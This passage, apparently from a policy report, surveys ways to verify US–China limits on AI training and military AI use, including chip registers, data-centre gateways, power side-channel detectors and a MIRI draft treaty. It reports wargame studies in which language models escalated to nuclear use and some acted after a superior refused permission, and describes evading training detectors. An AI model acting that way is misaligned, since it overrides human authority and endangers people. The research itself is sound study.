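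Inspectors would compare the register with the sales records of chip makers and server companies. Even a secret government programme has probably bought its chips through ordinary suppliers at some point. However, Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and American sales records would not show that China has them.

### Checking what the chips do

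Counting chips shows what a country could train, but not what it is training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models came from the declared code and data, that those models comply with the rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that no hidden sites exist. The study covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

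Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | States may distrust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
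| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate total computing, which must match the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved, and the analysis needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors question engineers and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
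| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and cyber operations | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Six layers are useful because a cheat must defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but a government that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Silencing them would be easier in a military laboratory, where staff already face prison for revealing secrets.

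Interviews could reach many of the people with relevant knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to building frontier models. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, possibly with an official from the researcher's own government in the room. That official's presence might prevent abuse, but it would discourage candour. Electricians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers know about data centres too, and a secret project would need many of them.

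Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified. But they expect that states could evade the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress, so the three layers that depend on people are the most readily available for now.

### Inside the chip or outside it

Features built into a chip give the clearest view of what the chip is doing, and some already exist. Many chips have a secure enclave, a protected area where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing or altering it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that enclaves are fast but that users must trust the company that made the hardware.

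Rival states rarely have that trust. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design during decades of arms-control talks, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique could rule out sabotage by a highly capable state. An attacker could alter the material of individual transistors or swap a component inside the chip package, and no software update would repair the damage.

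New chip features also take time. Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate of two to five years to develop features that would resist a competent state that fears getting caught. Replacing the world's chips could then take another four years, although Scher and colleagues think engineers could modify existing chips in one or two. Weaker versions of the features might be ready within months.

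Devices outside the chip can be quicker to install. Scher and Thiergart describe a guard processor that sits beside an AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Both sides would still have to trust the guard processor.

Cankaya and colleagues try to remove even that requirement. In their design, all data entering or leaving a data centre passes through a gateway, which works as follows:

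1. The gateway removes places where an operator could hide a message, such as spare fields in the data packets or tiny variations in their timing. The two sides generate any random numbers jointly, so neither can choose them.
2. It computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
3. The inspector receives only the hashes. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent, so the operator can confirm that no secrets are leaking out.
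4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether it fits the declared work.

A modest random sample of records is enough to detect falsification. If the operator has falsified a fraction *p* of its records, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 0.1% of records false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the operator, however much data the site handles.

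The gateway controls only what leaves, like the American inspectors who, as *If you can't trust then verify* recounts, stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed every container big enough to hold a banned missile. An operator could still train a forbidden model but could not send it out over the network. Guards or cameras would have to stop anyone from carrying it out on a disk, and an intelligence agency might use the model inside the building.

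### Access in place of technology

Scher and Thiergart concede that most verification methods need years of research, but they argue that states could manage without many of them by letting inspectors in. For example, inspectors who can visit a data centre don't need its chips to report their location.

Inspectors with access to a data centre could also impose crude but effective restrictions. Chips training a large model must exchange huge amounts of data, while a finished model only needs to receive questions and send back text. Inspectors could therefore divide the data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The site could still serve users, but its chips could not efficiently train a large model together. This would require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

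If no other check works, the chips can be switched off. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires this wherever inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, with someone on site to confirm that they stay off. This is the best reply to the claim that verification is impossible, because states can verify that a machine is idle. The unsolved problem is how to verify compliance while keeping most of the machine's usefulness.

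The argument is weaker for armed forces because physical access is what they are least willing to grant. Access can therefore replace immature technology only at sites where the transparency-security trade-off is already mild.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks, a threat to human survival. Their draft of November 2025 would stop countries from moving towards it, possibly for decades. The limits are as follows:

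| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No notice required |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Notice, approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared, monitored site |

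The draft's rules on clusters help enforce its rules on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, the banned level. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the banned level in under three hours. Occasional visits would not catch such a short run, so the draft requires continuous monitoring.

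The cap is severe. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to leave a margin in case algorithms improve, and the draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. States could use similar checks to enforce a higher cap.

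The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powers might join later. A technical body would keep the register, coordinate inspections and adjust the rules, but either government could veto its decisions. Both governments would continue their own intelligence work, and the technical body would pass them everything it learned.

A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. However, the council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Doing so would look suspicious, but it would still keep inspectors out.

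The draft does not exempt military and intelligence sites, but it allows the technical body to adapt its methods to a site's sensitivity, with more automated monitoring, less access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues recognise that armed forces may want no monitoring, and that other parties may resent special treatment. A more serious problem is that automated methods are less mature than human inspection, yet the arrangement relies on them most at the sites where a violation could be most dangerous.

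### One training run from notice to finding

Suppose an army wants to train a logistics model with 5 × 10²³ operations on a cluster of 1,000 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, this would take about six days. Under their draft, with additions from the other proposals, the run would proceed like this:

1. The army's government has already registered the cluster. Inspectors have counted the chips and installed cameras.
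2. Before training begins, the government sends the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the computation required. Officials may examine the data under supervision but may not take copies away.
3. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site check that the code uses only approved techniques. Both must agree in writing before the run can start.
4. During the run, instruments record power use and network traffic. The army saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and hands them over on request. It may make only minor changes that the technical body has approved in advance.
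5. Trusted computers repeat randomly chosen parts of the run. If repeating the work from one checkpoint produces the next, the army probably did what it declared. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using several different machines for this, which reduces dependence on any one of them.
6. Inspectors add up the computing time. The declared run should take about 140,000 chip-hours, and any substantial extra activity needs an explanation.
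7. The technical body may test the finished model for dangerous abilities. If the evidence is consistent, the matter ends there. If not, another country can raise a concern, which the army's government must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days.

If a country's answer was unsatisfactory, the matter would go to the council, which could demand more monitoring, order the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. The United States and China could again block findings against themselves, but the other country would still have the inspection data and could draw its own conclusion.

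The army would probably object most to the second step, because its logistics data would show where it keeps its units and supplies.

The sixth step is harder when a country has many more chips. A banned run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. On this cluster that is nearly twelve days, which would be difficult to hide. But a country with a million H100s has 720 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If it could spread training across many sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, a banned run would take only 0.04% of that time. Inspectors probably couldn't resolve such a small discrepancy with power meters alone. A higher cap would give them more room for error but would also allow more capable models.

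### What researchers tested in 2026

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether an outsider can tell from a chip's physical behaviour that it is training an AI model. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a current probe to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered.

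They then tried to disguise the training, most successfully with a diluted form of low-rank adaptation, which retrains a model with little computing power by adjusting a small set of added numbers. The software detected this method only 48% to 88% of the time, until the researchers added a rule that raised detection to at least 98%. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) instead used readings from the chips' own sensors and reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43% against one disguise. An operator can also fake a chip's own readings more easily than those from a probe that the inspector controls.

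Both teams taught their software what training looks like, whereas Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a detector only what the declared work looks like, so that it would flag anything else. This suits a treaty under which operators must declare everything they run. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU and tried five ways of hiding training, such as alternating it with ordinary work or running the two side by side. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

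Kimpson also tampered with the recordings from which the detector learns. When the recordings left out some of the declared work, the detector raised constant alarms, so the problem was obvious. Contaminated recordings were more dangerous. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of calibration recordings made the detector miss the best-disguised run completely, and it raised no alarms on declared work. It still recognised undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it on such training would have thought it was working. The recordings have to come from the operator's own chips, so inspectors would need enough access to supervise the recording closely.

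These results are encouraging, but they are far from enough to verify a treaty. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector, whereas a hostile government's would. A data centre runs many models for many customers, so inspectors would have to record every kind of declared work. Kimpson and two colleagues have also detected hidden training in the power use of a whole data centre, but only in simulation.

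Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues published a design and estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that workshop participants were planning small demonstrations with off-the-shelf parts. The field still lacks a trial in a working data centre in which experts from a rival state try to defeat the system.

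### Cost, delay and political will

The prototypes would be cheap, but Scher and colleagues accept that the limits in their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. A higher cap would reduce these losses, but the treaty would still need inspectors, monitoring equipment and trusted computers.

Treaty bodies may also move too slowly. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes an inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons but warns that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their procedures continually. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days. Its timetable is less convincing, because countries would have 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit into declared sites, while an appendix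 allows two years to track down the smallest of those clusters.

Another reason delay makes verification harder is that it is easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably too weak for their ordinary use to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is harder to defend now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. A treaty signed today might have to require monitoring of what models do as well as how developers train them.

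The largest obstacle is political will, which Scher and colleagues say does not exist. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Days later, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported a much cooler attitude in Washington. The two governments also have opposite reasons to dislike a freeze. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, and *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) warns that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second.

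Public opinion is more favourable. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Those respondents would not necessarily support having Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

Supporters reply that better verification can create political will. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether he would support a pause, partly because China might not stop. Reliable checks would address that doubt about China. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and helped make the 1987 missile treaty possible. Chinese and Western scholars have begun to study the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on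 earlier cooperation between the United States and China to explore what the two countries could verify.

A crisis could also change governments' minds quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a severe threat can push even bitter rivals to cooperate. But governments that waited for a crisis would have to rely on whatever methods were ready, currently inspectors, cameras, interviews and switching chips off.

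## The case for limiting uses instead of research

A cap on large-scale training would require a register of chips, foreign inspectors in data centres and sacrifices from civilian industry. Some advocates of restraint would forgo such a cap, let armed forces research whatever they like and restrict only what the finished systems may do, above all around nuclear weapons. Vaynman and Volpe come close to this view. They expect inspections of AI to be both necessary and intolerable, so they suggest managing behaviour instead. Others favour limits on use as their first choice because they think catastrophe would come from a few identifiable acts, such as an automated attack on a nuclear command network, and that rivals could agree to avoid those acts without trusting each other much.

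Uses are easier to define than research. "No machine may order a nuclear launch" is a short rule that will still make sense in twenty years, whereas officials would have to revise a compute threshold whenever algorithms improved. The rule also applies to both a purpose-built military program and an adapted commercial chatbot, so nobody has to tell them apart.

The United States and China also have a clearer shared interest in limiting uses than in limiting research. Unlike a cap on training, a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches takes away nothing that either government admits to wanting, since leaders have their own reasons not to hand that decision to a machine. Rivals can also make such a promise while continuing to compete. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent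 described an understanding with China on military AI and, in the same interview, defended limits on China's access to advanced chips.

Limiting uses also leaves less to inspect, since a rule about nuclear launches concerns the command systems of nine countries, while a rule about training concerns every large data centre in the world. Some violations might be discovered without inspectors, because a government whose network is attacked can investigate on its own. But the government has to notice the attack first, and some victims of Anthropic's models did not notice.

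In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* set out specific limits on use that the United States and China might each accept. The American proposals came from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and the Chinese ones from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who had both taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems on its own, and would add protection for energy, finance and healthcare. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes their worry that an AI could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall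 under someone else's control, and interfere with a rival's command network. The rival would then have minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

Part of the evidence for such rules comes from experiments in which language models play national leaders. In an early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight copies of the same model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy could choose up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Some games began in peace, others after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated to some degree, most of them even from a peaceful start, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, so the study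 now matters mainly as a template for later experiments.

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models, in scenarios where a model's task conflicted with avoiding catastrophic harm. Most of the models took the catastrophic action in between 13% and 99% of runs, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused in the war scenarios. Some models went ahead after a superior had refused permission, and stronger reasoning did not make a model safer. If a model may ignore an order to wait, any rule about human authority needs a barrier outside the model, such as a launch key that no software can turn.

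In each of the 21 games in *AI Arms and Influence*, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 available actions included eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose any of them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Gemini 3 Flash deliberately started an all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. When a model used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

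*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found more restraint. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered many variants of each scenario, five times per variant, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use. But every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

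Some of the difference between the two studies comes from the length of the games. Games in *AI Arms and Influence* lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28% of games that long. The actual figures ranged from 64% to 86%, so there must be another cause, probably that the models faced an opponent who retaliated and that they could lose.

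The answers in the larger study were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though part of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by up to eight percentage points.

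*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the last move of a crisis whose first nine rounds were fixed, varying only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Several refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave inside a planning tool that words the question differently.

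None of this proves that a model would do worse than a person. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as consulting allies or asking for more information. They cite a wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The experiments are better evidence against relying on tests. If a model's behaviour changes with a deadline, a different language or a repeat of the same question, no government can certify it as a safe decision-maker, so restricting its role is the more dependable precaution.

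### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is still the most precise commitment on military AI that the two countries have put in writing, and it covers only that decision. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now said something similar. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the 2024 statement an important point of convergence, but AsiaOne reports that she also saw signs of both countries integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

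The September 2026 summit in Washington produced procedures but no limits. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the accounts that the two governments published. The Americans announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange was due by November. In the Chinese account, the two countries would continue their dialogue and work together to prevent misuse, and "AI must be kept under human control". That statement is much broader than the 2024 wording but also much vaguer, because it doesn't specify a weapon or a decision.

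Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". In the same sentence he added that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said the agreement meant that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

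These are different rules. The first would cover a drone's choice of each target, while the last would let a general order an offensive and leave every later decision to autonomous weapons. Requiring a person to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring a person to decide, since someone who only watches a screen counts as involved.

No written text establishes which version the leaders meant. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that none of the statements released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. According to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China, in its account, again called for keeping AI "always under human control". Neither side has explained how the arrangement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). If one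 government accused the other of breaking the promise, the accused government could reply that it had promised something else.

### The 2026 Review Conference

In the same week, a much larger group of states tried and failed to begin work on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They made the attempt at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it.

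However, the convention operates by consensus, and Jurist reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate for treaty talks. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. Most participating governments replied that this law was not designed for automated targeting.

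As a compromise, the conference instructed a group of governmental experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

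The 98 states could negotiate elsewhere, as earlier coalitions did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. But a treaty without the United States and Russia would leave out two of the armed forces whose behaviour matters most. Even a treaty that included them would do little about nuclear escalation, because the convention deals with conventional weapons. The treaty might help prevent an existential catastrophe mainly in an indirect way, since its drafters will have to define human control of a weapon and nuclear powers could borrow the definition.

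### Can anyone check that a human decided?

Imagine two drones of the same type on a runway. One waits for an operator's approval before it fires and the other does not. The difference may be a single software setting, which a technician could change as soon as the inspectors had left. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. They rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort, well below their forecast for rules on data centres. They considered four things that a state might try to prove about a weapon:

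| Claim | How the state would prove it | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot fire the weapon | A neutral expert examines the hardware and confirms that the AI has no access to the firing mechanism | The examination exposes the design, and engineers could change the hardware later |
| The weapon cannot operate with full autonomy | The state shows that the processor, memory or power supply is too weak | This also exposes the design |
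| The weapon runs an approved model | The hardware displays a fingerprint of the installed model | Suitable hardware does not yet exist, and armed forces update their software often |
| The army used the weapon within the rules | The weapon keeps records for neutral analysts to examine later | The records reveal military operations, and analysts may doubt that they are genuine |

The first two methods avoid the software problem by examining hardware, which is slower to change. But an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to devise countermeasures. A state could also evade the first method by having an automated system elsewhere transmit the order to fire. This would still limit the weapon somewhat, because it would have to stay in radio contact, which an enemy can jam.

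To check which model is installed in a weapon, inspectors would have to establish that a model obeys the rules, watch technicians load it, and later confirm that the same model was still there. The weapon would have to keep the model encrypted, or anyone who recovered the wreckage could steal it. Harack and colleagues think engineers might make this kind of verification work with several years of focused effort, but they are very uncertain whether it is feasible.

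Record-keeping needs the least new technology. It could work as follows:

1. The weapon records what its sensors detected and what its operator ordered.
2. The army computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the records and sends it to the other side. It can bundle a day's or a week's fingerprints together, so that they do not reveal how many weapons are in the field.
3. The records themselves stay secret until an agreed date, possibly after the war.
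4. Neutral analysts then check that the records match the fingerprints and that a human approved each attack.

The fingerprints stop an army from rewriting its records afterwards, but they cannot show that the records were accurate when it made them. The delay is a bigger problem, because a check made years later would come too late to prevent an escalation to nuclear war. Harack and colleagues suggest that such a check could still deter some abuses and help to establish legal norms.

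Limits on automation are even harder to verify in nuclear command. To prove that only a person can order a launch, a state would have to show a rival how its launch orders travel, which is what an attacker would most like to know. In practice, each side has to rely on the other's interest in keeping people in control. But a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want a response that needs no leader. *AI Arms and Influence* cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A state that automated its forces to deter rivals would have to tell them, but one that did so to respond faster could keep it secret.

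A human may also decide in name only. Rivera and colleagues warned in 2024 that people could come to follow an AI's advice with little thought, which would leave the AI in charge. AI is central to the "make sense" part of the Pentagon's strategy for joining up its command systems, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the strategy also aims to integrate nuclear command and communications. If a president ordered a launch because an AI had wrongly concluded that an attack was under way, the order would comply with the 2024 statement and with every version of the Shenzhen agreement.

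Jiang's proposal for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" addresses part of this problem. He wants to prevent the two countries from using the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. To be useful in a nuclear crisis, the definition would have to cover how long the person in control has to decide and whether they can see any evidence that has not passed through the same AI.

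Rules on advice of this kind may be easier to verify than rules on drones, because the model that gives the advice probably runs in a data centre. Harack and colleagues describe ways armed forces might one day prove, without revealing anything else, that such a model had followed agreed rules. But armed forces would have to let a verification system process the questions their commanders asked during a crisis, and few would risk that.

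### Dangers that come before use

Rules on use do little to prevent harm that a system causes before anyone deploys it, such as the harm Anthropic's models caused during safety tests. A military laboratory could keep every promise about human control of weapons and still lose control of a model it was testing.

Defenders of the approach can stretch their rules to cover some of this. If an escaped model entered a rival's nuclear command network, it would break Sisson's rule that only humans may start such an attack, even if its developers had not intended it. The rule would therefore give governments a reason to isolate their test systems properly. But it would take effect only after an intrusion, which would be too late if the first serious loss of control is irreversible.

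A list of forbidden acts also covers only the dangers its drafters foresee, and the dangers of AI are harder to foresee than those of nuclear weapons. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) described the catastrophic risks of nuclear use as certain and comparatively well understood, and those of AI as uncertain, changing, and spread across military and civilian life.

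People who mainly fear nuclear escalation may find these gaps tolerable, but the gaps remove most of the reason for an agreement if the main fear is loss of control.

### What an incident channel can do without proof

Many supporters of limits on use accept that states could not verify them, but argue that some measures reduce danger anyway. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that lower the risk of accidental escalation by improving communication and transparency between rivals. Lonergan puts the dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 in this category. They would not slow either country's research or alter the balance of power, and they come with no enforcement or verification. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology, and suggest that confidence-building measures could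 come first.

Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents shows how this might work. Suppose one country's defensive AI detects suspicious activity and responds automatically, and another country mistakes the response for an attack and prepares to retaliate. The first country could call to explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that officials were still investigating it. The caller would only have to persuade the other government to wait, not prove compliance with any treaty.

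An attacker could make the same call to buy time. The receiving government would have to judge the message by what followed, such as whether the operation stopped and whether the caller provided technical details that the receiving government's experts could check. A warning without such evidence would be of little use in a crisis, though it might still help between governments that had previously exchanged honest reports of smaller incidents.

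A more practical objection to a hotline for AI incidents is that nobody may answer it. Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could escalate in minutes. The hotline would therefore need officers with advance permission to answer and share basic facts.

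China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, whereas the US government divides responsibility among several bodies. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals by Sisson and Jiang, although the channel agreed in September resembles the hotline they proposed.

An incident channel could also cover research, which other limits on use mostly do not. A government whose experimental model had escaped could warn its rivals what to look for without revealing how it had built the model. But it would have to admit the escape, and a military laboratory developing cyber weapons in secret would have strong reasons to say nothing.

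## The case for deterrence or military advantage instead of agreement

Training caps, incident channels and promises about nuclear launches all depend on some cooperation from a rival. Many strategists would rather rely on their own country's strength. Some want a lead in military AI large enough to protect the country whatever its rivals do. Others would hold rivals back by threatening to wreck any AI project that went too far. Neither policy requires a rival's agreement, though both require good intelligence about its research.

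### Why arms control might restrain only the honest

In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), the British-American strategist Colin Gray made the classic case against relying on arms control. He argued that states build weapons because they have political quarrels, so the bitter enemies that most need limits will not give up weapons they may need against each other. Friendly states would readily do so, but limits between them hardly matter. A year later Gray wrote that the hostility that creates the need for arms control "is the very reason why arms control must fail".

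Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, restates this view for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and adds that treaties constrain democracies more than dictatorships, because democracies tend to obey even the spirit of an agreement while authoritarian states exploit the loopholes and then cheat. Dodge argues that elected governments also have a reason to play down the other side's violations, because admitting them would mean telling voters that they had become less safe. Dodge cites Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty from 1919, Japan's breaches of its naval limits, and Soviet forces larger than agreements allowed. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in the 1990s and, in Dodge's account, lost much of its ability to design and produce warheads, while Russia and China kept theirs.

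Dodge's cases are naval and nuclear, but the argument may be stronger for AI. A state that builds a battleship in breach of a treaty gains one ship, whereas a forbidden model could speed up research on the next model, so a state that complies might fall further behind every month. Governments also knew about much of the cheating that Dodge describes and did little about it, a problem that better sensors in data centres would not solve.

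Gray's theory is hard to disprove, however. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I in 1972, while Moscow was arming North Vietnam, and in 1987 they signed a missile treaty that eliminated a whole class of weapons. A follower of Gray can answer that SALT I's limits did not matter much and that the Cold War was ending by 1987. The theory also does not allow for the possibility that even bitter enemies would have a selfish reason to accept limits if they feared losing control of AI.

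### What a lead would be worth

A state that was far ahead in military AI would have less to fear from a rival's secret programme, and might be able to slow down for safety work without falling behind. Some analysts think a lead could even free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a missile defence that stops every missile.

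In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. A disarming strike would have to work the first time against every weapon at once, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its command computers from networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with an enormous advantage in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, a lead offers less protection than its supporters hope and poses less of a threat than rivals may fear.

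Pursuing a lead has its own dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A country that is losing ground may automate its nuclear forces, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. And because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, two countries could go to war, each believing it is ahead. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the gravest danger, because a lead does not protect a state from its own AI.

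### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject both a bid for monopoly, which rivals would not tolerate, and a voluntary halt, which nobody could enforce. They propose deterrence instead and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It works as follows:

1. A state prepares to hand its AI research over to AI. In this "intelligence recursion", a large fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human researchers, so a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in capability.
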